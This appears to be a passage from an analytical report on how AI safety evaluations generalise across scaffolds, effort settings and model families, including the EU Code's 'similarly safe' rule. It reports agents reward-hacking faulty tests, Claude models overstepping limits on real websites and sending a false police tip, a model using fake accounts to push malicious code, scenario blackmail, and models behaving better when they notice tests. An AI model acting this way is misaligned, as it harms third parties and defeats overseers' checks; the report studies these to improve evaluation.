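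In a smaller experiment, turning multiple-choice questions into open ones raised measured safety by 4.8 points on bias and 19.6 on sycophancy. Gringras attributes these gaps to measurement, because a program scored one format and a language model scored the other. Format does not obviously explain the drop for Opus 4.6, though, since that model had the best sycophancy score when the questions were open. Llama's gain may not reflect better behaviour, because a scaffold that loses track of what the user believes could make a model look less sycophantic.

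The ReAct and critic results support testing a single configuration, because on average the bare model's safety score was a good guide to both. The difference between Opus and Llama supports testing more than one, because no scaffold was the worst for every model and an evaluator could not have predicted which would be worst. Gringras concludes that evaluators should test each configuration. People who regard every tested maximum as a lower bound can add that an untested scaffold might lower safety further than any of the four conditions did.

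The evidence is limited, whichever side uses it. The benchmarks measure bias, flattery and over-caution, which are very different from catastrophic misuse, and the scaffolds were defaults with no web access. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models tested, also helped build the testing software. Gringras reports that the map-reduce result holds without Opus and asks for an independent replication.

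### Agents that see a teammate cheat

In Gringras's study the scaffold changed the question, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) kept the question and the rules fixed and changed only what each agent could see of other agents' work. The paper reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task, so an agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

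Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These are its cheating rates in several of them:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Nothing from other agents, but a sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests counts as accepted | 44% |
| A team record with only honest work | 4% |
| A team record with a cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
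| A team record with a cheat and no label | 64% |
| The same, plus a warning from an honest teammate | 21% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap between 4% and 94% is far beyond chance.

Vaid considers it possible that the record increased cheating partly by raising the agents' ability, since a teammate's cheat shows how to pass the test. But the agents in the second row saw no cheat. Among lone agents that had read one sentence about how acceptance works, which adds no programming skill, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Showing lone agents a working cheat without a source raised the number that cheated only from 4 to 12 out of 60. The agents could already cheat, and the context changed how often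 they did.

Adding agents did not cause the change either. Among agents with an empty record, none of 155 cheated in teams of seven, and two of 159 cheated in teams of 256. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An evaluator could have predicted almost nothing about a team's behaviour from its size alone.

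The effect also carried over to a second problem with an empty record. Within one conversation, the cheating rate on that problem was 70% for agents that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on keeping the conversation. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

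When the record contained one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated, compared with 9% and 17% when it contained none. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the most capable models in the study, never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in the record it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is evidence against the idea that the strongest model behaves worst, but weak evidence that stronger models behave better, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and developers train their models differently. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

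The result matters for any claim about how often a model breaks rules, but not for a threshold based only on whether a model can carry out an attack. A test of a lone agent would have measured a cheating rate of about 7% for a model that cheats nearly every time in a team with an accepted cheat on record. The experiments don't show how often such a record arises in practice. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a broken test.

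### A false tip from a small model

Small models can also do harm outside controlled experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. They exploited a basic software flaw, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or token, used link-shortening services to get past a limit, and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

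According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned on 18 July to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached detectives. The police learned of it from Anthropic nearly twelve weeks later.

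Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* introduced Haiku 4.5 as smaller and faster than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026), Haiku 4.5 scores 735 on a test of office work, while the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 scores 1840. A developer who tested only its strongest model would have had no result for Haiku 4.5. A capability test of Haiku 4.5 would not have helped either, because filling in a web form takes no rare skill.

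The instructions also had a gap. They told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A larger model with the same instructions might have sent the same tip, or might have avoided using a police site for an example task. Anthropic has not published a comparison. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The case therefore shows that a small model can cause this kind of trouble, but it gives no evidence that small models cause more of it.

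Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring works. This remedy did not depend on any ranking of models, because no agent, whatever its size, can send a tip without internet access.

### When a more capable model behaves badly

The strongest evidence that greater capability can make harm worse concerns Claude Mythos 5, which is far more capable than Haiku 4.5. AISI gave it a simulated hacking exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), its actions affected real people and organisations outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to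 Push Malicious Code* (2026). A weak model would probably have failed at much of this, so here capability made the harm worse.

But models of similar capability did not all behave alike. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Mythos 5 kept going despite many signs that its targets were real. An internal research model of roughly equal capability stopped as soon as it concluded that its targets were real, but it continued in most reruns of the same situation. When Anthropic then simulated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful actions in most runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took such actions far too often, but less than half as often as Mythos 5.

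Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly by mistake, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model almost never checked whether it had permission, but it went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

In several other comparisons between generations, the more capable model also behaved better. In OpenAI's tests with tempting off-limits targets, described at the start, Astra behaved far better than the less capable Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 outperforms Sonnet 4.6 on coding and tool use and shows undesirable behaviour less often. Training can evidently improve behaviour while capability rises.

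These comparisons become less reliable as models become more capable, because a model that notices a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of their training or because they recognised the evaluation. The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar conduct in up to 96% of scenarios in tests of invented corporate dilemmas in 2025. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that models across the industry sometimes acted this way. The problem affects small models as well. Anthropic declined to report full results for Haiku 4.5 on the same scenarios because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which prevents a full comparison with Opus 4.

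Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use, and a propensity score for the strongest configuration is an unreliable upper bound on how badly even that configuration behaves in use.

### A strong model behind a strict filter

Safeguards can reverse which of two models behaves worse, even when the models' own tendencies are known. For example, a developer might put strict filters on its strong model because it crossed a capability threshold, and lighter filters on a weaker model that did not.

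| | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed without safeguards | 60% | 30% |
| Harmful requests that get through the safeguards | 5% | 30% |
| Harmful requests that succeed | 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% | 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% |

The weaker product is three times as dangerous per harmful request because its filters let through six times as many of these requests, while the stronger model is only twice as likely to succeed at the ones it receives. The weaker product is more dangerous whenever the ratio of the leak rates exceeds the ratio of the success rates. The stronger product's leak rate would have to triple, to 15%, for the two to be equally dangerous.

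Someone who can use either product will prefer the weaker one, because it gives them a 9% chance of success, compared with 3% for the stronger one. If the developer tightens the strong model's filters until only 1% gets through, the chance of success with that model falls to 0.6%, but the person can still use the weaker model and have a 9% chance. Cutting the weaker model's leak rate from 30% to 10% would lower their best chance to 3%.

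An evaluator who tested the products as sold would see scores of 3% and 9%, and might conclude that the second model is more capable. Testing helpful-only versions with the filters off removes the refusals and gives scores of 60% and 30%. These scores rank the models by capability, so the evaluator can apply the monotonicity argument to that ranking. The 60% is also the right figure for a thief who has stolen the first model's weights and does not face the filters.

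The helpful-only test cannot supply the second row of the table. Fable and Mythos, for example, share the same weights and therefore have the same capability without safeguards, but their filters differ. The developer has to measure each product's leak rate separately. With two models and four products, that means two capability tests and four safeguard tests. The helpful-only version also cannot replace the released one in tests of propensity, because training a model to comply changes the tendencies that such tests are meant to measure.

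Multiplying the two rows gives only an approximation, because it assumes that the requests that get through are as likely to succeed as the rest. Those requests may be vaguer and less useful to an attacker, or they may come from the most skilled users. Without that assumption, the share of requests that both get through and succeed can be anything up to the smaller of the two rates, which is 5% for the strong model and 30% for the weaker one. A safeguard test should therefore follow some requests to the end and check whether the answers would have worked.

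A filter that works on one model may not work as well on another, either. Anthropic checked its defences against the three main incidents in its September assessment. The filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those on Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. New monitors that check a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model but missed the one involving Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the most worrying incident.

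## Whether tests of a stronger model cover a weaker one

Developers usually release models in families and update them often. In July 2026 OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. No developer can run laboratory trials and expert red teaming on every release, so developers often test the strongest model most fully and rely on its results for the others. The reasoning is the same as for configurations. If the stronger model dominates the weaker one, a low score for the stronger model means the weaker one would also score low.

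### Two senses of dominance between models

Call everything in a configuration except the model its set-up. Let s(m,h,t) be the score of model m in set-up h on task t, and let U_m(t) be the model's best score on t over all set-ups. Model m could dominate model n in either of two senses:

- in every set-up: s(m,h,t) ≥ s(n,h,t) for all h and t; or
- at their best: U_m(t) ≥ U_n(t) for all t.

If model m dominates model n in every set-up, it also dominates n when each model is at its best. Let h\* be the set-up in which n does best on task t. Then U_n(t) = s(n,h\*,t) ≤ s(m,h\*,t) ≤ U_m(t). A claim about what attackers could achieve needs only the second kind of dominance. But evaluators usually have scores from one or two set-ups, and a lead in one set-up implies neither kind.

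A cheaper, weaker model can be more likely to solve a task than a stronger one on the same budget, even if it succeeds less often per attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model solves a hacking task in 30% of attempts at $10 each, and a weak one in 5% of attempts at $1 each. With a reliable checker, $10 buys either one attempt with the strong model and a 30% chance of success, or ten attempts with the weak one and a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% chance.

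### What Appendix 2 of the EU Code requires

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission has confirmed as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, formalizes this reasoning. Appendix 2 lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model and skip some duties. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model may qualify for manipulation but not for cyber offence.

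A model can serve as a *safe reference model* if it meets three criteria:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the Commission's AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as the tools and computing power it can use) and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models.
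3. The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the date rule, an old model can be a reference even if it never went through the full assessment. This matters less as models improve, because fewer new models score below those of early 2025.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
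2. On the relevant light-weight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, the new model's scores are *all* lower than or equal to the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

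Comparing benchmark by benchmark is stricter than comparing averages. A model that scores ten points lower on four benchmarks and ten points higher on a fifth has a lower average but does not qualify as weaker. Within a single benchmark, though, only the total score is compared. If the reference solves 25 of 50 tasks and the new model solves 20, five of those 20 could be tasks the reference never solves. Benchmarks that are too easy are also of little use, since two models can both score 98% even if one is far more capable at harder work.

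The condition on known differences covers much of what the scores miss. The Code lists "scalability", including fast inference and running many copies in parallel, among the affordances that can be a source of risk, so a developer should count a large drop in price or rise in speed as a difference. The condition also works well for products that share weights. Mythos has weaker filters than Fable, so a developer could not simply infer that Mythos is safe because Fable is. Inferring Fable's safety from Mythos's is much more reliable. The Code's glossary supports this reading, because "model" in such comparisons means a single version, and a difference in tools or safeguards is enough to make two versions distinct.

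Still, the condition covers only known differences, and a developer that has never run the new model in a better scaffold does not know how much the model would gain from one. It is debatable whether that gain counts as reasonably foreseeable, but the case for counting it gets stronger with each published example.

The Code guards against weak tests in two ways. Developers must run the light-weight benchmarks under the Code's general rules for evaluations, which include the elicitation duties of Appendix 3.2, so scores from a plain scaffold alone should not be enough. They must also add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference. The Code does not set a figure for this margin, or for the minor gains that a developer may disregard. The margin makes it harder for a model to qualify and the allowance for minor gains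 makes it easier, so a developer who wants a model to qualify has reason to keep the margin narrow and count more gains as minor.

### What a developer may skip

| Duty in the Code | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent outside experts evaluate the model before release | Lifted |
| After release, outside evaluators get free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards | Lifted |
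| The developer updates the Model Report every six months for its most capable models | Lifted if the model qualifies for every risk identified |
| The developer publishes a summary of the Model Report where this helps to assess or reduce risks | Lifted |

The developer still has to send the AI Office a Model Report and justify in it how both the reference model and the new model meet their criteria.

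Outside evaluators have limited time, so it makes sense to spend it on the strongest model. But the exemption also leaves fewer people who might find that the comparison was wrong. On CORE-Bench, a researcher who was not on the testing team told the testers that their score for Opus 4.5 was far too low. He was not fully an outsider, because he worked at Anthropic, the model's developer. Outsiders can still test a model that is on the market, but without the duty of access they may have to pay for it and may not get a version that complies with harmful requests.

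A reference can also lose its status, for example when new tests show that its risks are not acceptable after all. The developer then has six months to find another reference or to bring the dependent model under the full rules, including every step it had skipped. Better techniques added 2.5 points a month in the earlier example, which would come to 15 points over six months. But the developer cannot just wait out the six months, because losing the reference would normally also require it to update the Model Report within a reasonable time.

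The text is less clear about whether model B, which qualifies by comparison with model A, can be the reference for model C. A reference must have completed the full assessment, and the six-month rule describes models like B as exempt from parts of it, which suggests that B cannot. If it could, small tolerated gains would add up. After ten updates that each gained one point, the latest model would be ten points above the only fully tested one.

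### How Anthropic and OpenAI treat model families

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, compares models overall rather than benchmark by benchmark. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models. Between reports, it must analyse a new public model separately only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic covers a weaker model in the next report, where it expects to analyse similar models together and justify the grouping.

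Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model once it determines that the model could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well beyond those of any model already analysed. A greater tendency to misbehave could therefore prompt one. The policy would not require an analysis of a public model that behaved worse than its predecessor but was no more capable, although Anthropic also publishes system cards, which report tests of behaviour.

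The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August runs to more than sixty pages, of which about one is under the heading "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2". Model 2 is the more capable of two successors to Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff already used it heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). One page may be enough to cover the other models' capabilities if they are clearly weaker, but it is harder to justify for their behaviour, given the trouble that the small Haiku 4.5 caused with its false tip.

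Faults in the reference model's tests also affect any comparison with it. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations in 2024 lacked basic elicitation, such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. Weak elicitation lowers the reference model's scores, which makes it harder for later models to qualify, but it also makes the original finding of safety less reliable.

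In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI treated all three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and judged that none reached High for AI self-improvement. Extending a flagship's High rating to smaller models in the same family errs on the side of caution, but extending a "not High" finding is safe only if the flagship dominates them. OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities, and listed one new kind of classifier for Sol and Terra only.

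The same card has tests of behaviour in which the order of the three models changes from row to row. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not overwrite the user's data | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Does not overwrite data and completes the task | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Avoids disallowed gore | 0.708 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Avoids disallowed help with violent crime | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.940 |
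| Avoids disallowed extremist content | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The smaller models were worse than Sol at protecting data and avoiding gore. Sol scored lowest of the three in six of the eight categories of disallowed content, but always by less than two points, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also replayed past conversations, with the new model writing the last reply, to forecast how often disallowed content would appear in real use, but it did this only for Sol. Judging by the table, a forecast for Sol could be far too low for Luna's gore and about right for most other content.

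### Whether model rankings survive a change of scaffold

All these rules assume that the developer knows which model is stronger and that this ranking does not depend on the scaffold. Ndzomga (2026) found that changing the scaffold changes models' absolute scores but leaves their rankings stable. However, data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard show large reorderings on most benchmarks. For example, in the CORE-Bench scores given earlier, the order from best to worst with CORE-Agent was Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4. With Claude Code it was Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 fell from first to last, and four of the six pairs of models switched order.

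Both findings can be right, because a ranking can be stable as a whole and unstable near the top. Starace's results on the harder GAIA questions show how:

| Rank | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
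| 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For five models it is 1 − 6D/120, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Between ReAct and planner-actor-rater, GPT-5.5 and Gemini each move one place and Opus moves two, so D = 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the correlation is 0.7. The other two pairs of scaffolds also give 0.7. Each scaffold has a different winner, even though the rankings look fairly stable by this measure. Adding more weak models would raise the correlation without making the top three any more predictable.

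Chance also reorders models with similar success rates. If two models have true success rates of 50% and 55% in both of two scaffolds, and each scaffold is tested on 50 independent tasks, the measured order will be opposite in the two scaffolds about 36% of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 70%, this happens only about 3% of the time. Most entries on the leaderboard rest on a single run, so some of its reorderings are probably due to chance.

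Noise does not explain all of these reversals. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.1 led Opus 4.5 by four tasks out of 45 in CORE-Agent, a gap that could easily be noise, but trailed by 16 in Claude Code, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. A model tuned to work in a particular scaffold can gain far more from it than other models do. A study that mostly varies general-purpose scaffolds would therefore show fewer such effects than one that includes a developer's own scaffold.

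Within a model family, whether a stronger model's tests cover a weaker one depends on the size of the gap between them. In all three of Starace's scaffolds, Opus beat Sonnet and Sonnet beat Haiku, and Haiku's best score (50.7%) was below Opus's worst (55.8%). Relying on a flagship's capability tests for a much smaller model of the same generation therefore looks reasonable, though this is one benchmark and the averages could hide tasks on which Haiku wins. Relying on a predecessor's tests is harder to justify for an update that performs about as well. Such an update can qualify under Appendix 2 with scores equal to or just below the reference model's, and when scores are that close, their order is least likely to hold under a new scaffold.

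### A weaker-looking model that overtakes its reference

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer compares a new model with a safe reference on three light-weight benchmarks. A model's skill is the share of tasks it could solve if no runs were wasted. The scaffold wastes some runs, for instance because the model's edit commands arrive malformed, as Kimi K3's did in OpenHands. The model's score is its skill times the share of runs not wasted.

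With the plain scaffold, 90% of the older reference model's runs survive but only 70% of the new model's do, because the scaffold suits the older model. A better scaffold raises both figures to 95%.

| Benchmark | Skill, reference | Skill, new model | Plain scaffold, reference | Plain scaffold, new model | Better scaffold, reference | Better scaffold, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short commands | 80% | 90% | 72% | 63% | 76% | 85.5% |
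| Finding bugs | 60% | 70% | 54% | 49% | 57% | 66.5% |
| Writing exploits | 40% | 50% | 36% | 35% | 38% | 47.5% |

The new model scores lower than the reference on every benchmark in the plain scaffold, but 9.5 points higher on every benchmark in the better one. In the plain scaffold, it looks weaker whenever its skill is less than 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 times the reference's, so it could be more than a quarter better and still score lower on every benchmark. Adding a fourth or fifth benchmark in the same scaffold would not help much, because the same fault lowers all the new model's scores.

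A safety margin helps only if it is wide enough. If the new model had to score at least five points below the reference on every benchmark, it would fail because it trails by only one point on exploits. But if the plain scaffold wasted half of the new model's runs instead of 30%, the model would score 45%, 35% and 25%, at least 11 points below the reference on every benchmark. It would then pass even if the required margin were ten points, and it would still be 9.5 points ahead in the better scaffold.

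The interaction between model and scaffold is how many more points the new model gains from the better scaffold than the reference does. The new model trails in the plain scaffold, and it overtakes the reference in the better one whenever the interaction is larger than that deficit. In the table, the interactions are 18.5, 14.5 and 10.5 points.

Real interactions can be larger. On CORE-Bench with the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 42% and Opus 4.1 scored 51%, so with Opus 4.1 as the reference, Opus 4.5 would have looked like the weaker model. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 78% and Opus 4.1 scored 42%. The condition on known differences should have kept Opus 4.5 from qualifying as weaker, since Anthropic presented it as its newest model and had good reason to expect greater capability. A test based on scores alone would have ruled it out only with a very wide margin. Switching scaffolds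 changed the gap between the models by 20 of the 45 tasks, or 44 points, and a new model would have to score about 7% to trail a reference score of 51% by that much.

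## How to check dominance instead of assuming it

A few hundred extra runs would have revealed many of the failures described so far. Evaluators can use the model and danger in question to test whether one configuration covers the rest, instead of relying on results from other models.

### Counting reversals

A *reversal* is a task that the presumed weaker configuration solves and the presumed strongest one does not. Suppose an evaluator runs both on the same 60 tasks and finds no reversals. If reversals occurred on a share r of all the tasks that matter, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^60. At r = 5%, that is 0.95^60 = 4.6%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the reversal rate is below about 5%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tasks, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a reversal.

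This treats the 60 tasks as a random sample of the tasks that matter, which a hand-built test suite rarely is. Finding no reversals is also weak evidence if the weaker configuration solved few tasks. If it solved 10 of the 60, only those 10 could have reversed, and the stronger configuration might still fail up to 26% of the tasks the weaker one can solve.

Chance also produces reversals, so finding some does not prove that dominance fails. Suppose two identical configurations each attempt 60 tasks once. Each has a 95% chance of solving each of 20 easy tasks, a 50% chance on each of 20 borderline tasks and a 5% chance on each of 20 hard tasks. A borderline task reverses with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and an easy or hard one with probability 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75%. The evaluator should expect about seven reversals and about seven differences in the opposite direction.

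*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) counted reversals for eight models at different effort settings. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, raising GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort gained five tasks and lost eight, lowering its total from 76 to 73 of 89. If the two settings were equally good, each of the 13 changed tasks would be as likely to flip one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time, so the drop is weak evidence that extra-high effort is worse. A balanced split doesn't show that the settings are equivalent either, since each might be better at different tasks.

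Only repeated attempts can separate these possibilities. Sun and colleagues also analysed runs on 113 long programming tasks, with four attempts at each effort level. They counted a task as lost if the lower level solved it at least once and the higher level failed all four times. Every step up in effort lost at least one task for every model, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 and gained 7 between high and extra-high. Yet Sun and colleagues concluded that such losses occur about as often as expected by chance. Counting a task as solved after any success moves the noise to harder tasks, so a task that both settings solve in 16% of attempts will still look lost a quarter of the time.

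For a single task, four attempts per configuration can establish only an extreme reversal. If the configurations were equally good and had four successes between them, the weaker one would get all four by chance once in 70 cases. If they had three successes, it would get all three once in 14. With ten attempts each and ten successes in total, it would get eight or more about 1% of the time.

Giving two configurations ten attempts at each of 60 tasks would take 1,200 runs. An evaluator can use fewer runs by giving each configuration one attempt at every task, then giving both ten fresh attempts at only the tasks that reversed, meaning the weaker configuration succeeded and the stronger one failed. With seven such tasks, this takes 120 + 140 = 260 runs. The evaluator must leave the first attempts out of the final count, because they determined which tasks were rerun. This method can miss reversals.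 If the weaker configuration solves a task 30% of the time and the stronger one never does, the first pass misses the reversal 70% of the time.

The same check applies when a stronger model stands in for a weaker one. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. Some of those reversals may be noise, but even the low end of that range is about twice the 5% upper limit that finding no reversals in 60 tasks would support.

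### Does the weaker configuration add anything?

Even real reversals matter to an attacker only if the weaker configuration does more than another attempt with the stronger one would. Sun and colleagues tested this on the 113 programming tasks. They allowed one retry after a failure and compared three ways of using the two attempts:

| Model | Both at the lower effort | Lower, then higher | Both at the higher effort |
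|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The levels were low and extra-high, except for GLM-5.2, which used high and maximum. Two attempts at the higher level beat a mixture for all five models, which supports testing only the highest effort on tasks like these. But the comparison used the weakest available alternative to the top level. For Sonnet 5, the level just below the top solved more tasks than the top level (90 against 85), so a mixture of those two would be a harder test.

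This control works for any pair of configurations. To learn whether nine other configurations add anything, an evaluator should compare them with nine more attempts at the presumed strongest one.

### Testing several levels of one resource

A *ladder* tests several levels of one resource to find where performance peaks. If the best score comes at the top level, the ladder was too short. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attacked two simulated networks at different compute budgets. Performance rose by a similar amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor, and never levelled off. On its narrower hacking tasks, AISI found that the newest models were still improving at budgets above 100 million tokens.

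Testing models at successive levels of reasoning effort gives more varied results. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business data, *LOLPlay* (2026) on the video game League of Legends, and *Reveree* (2026) on reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code).

| Test | Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argo-Bench (210 tasks) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
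| Argo-Bench (210 tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| LOLPlay (36 tasks) | Astra | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | – |
| Reveree | Claude Opus | 51.7 | – | 48.3 | 44.8 |

On Argo-Bench, testing only the top level would have found the best score for both models. In the game, Astra dropped from nine tasks to six. More thinking did not help there, possibly because the game continues while the model thinks, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of delay. Reveree's result is the most worrying for a cyber evaluator because low effort looked best for Opus. However, the three scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, and if those are the actual counts, each drop is a single task.

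Some apparent peaks will be due to chance. If five effort levels were equally good, the top one would score best only one time in five, so four in five comparisons would show a peak at a lower level. An evaluator who finds such a peak should run that level and the top level again with fresh attempts.

Scores that rise with effort can also mislead. Sun and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose software environment accidentally contained the official solutions. The model solved 27 tasks at low effort and 34 at extra-high. It opened the official solution on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high. After the researchers removed the solutions and restricted internet access, it solved 26, 25, 27 and 26 tasks at the four levels from low to extra-high. The original increase therefore came mostly from the model looking up the solutions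 more often at higher effort.

It also helps to record how much of the resource the agent used at each level, because a higher setting does not always mean more compute. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), the agent Codex used more tokens at the highest effort setting (170,500) than at the lowest (69,600), as expected, but its performance had almost no relation to the number of tokens.

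### Varying several things together

A ladder holds everything else fixed, so it cannot reveal that the best level of one resource depends on another. A *factorial design* can, because it tests combinations. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, in which the model reviews its own work. These are the scores of two open-weight models on 100 questions, where 1 is perfect:

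| Model | Tools only | Tools and reflection | Effect of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.284 | 0.212 | −0.072 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.369 | 0.441 | +0.072 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.072 − (−0.072) = 0.144. An evaluator who chose the scaffold using the small model would have dropped reflection and recorded 0.369 for the large model instead of 0.441. The true interaction is probably somewhat smaller. When Liu repeated the small model's test ten times, reflection lowered its score by only 0.040, and the large model's result comes from a single run.

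Measuring an interaction takes many runs because it combines four scores. If each score has a typical chance error of s, the difference between two scores has an error of about 1.4s, and an interaction has an error of 2s. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single score therefore takes four times as many runs in every cell. For example, in tests by Shi and colleagues, GLM-5.1 solved eight more bug-finding tasks at high effort than at low effort when it had a verifier, and seven more when it didn't. The interaction is one task out of 60, but its chance error is about six tasks, so a large interaction in either direction is still possible.

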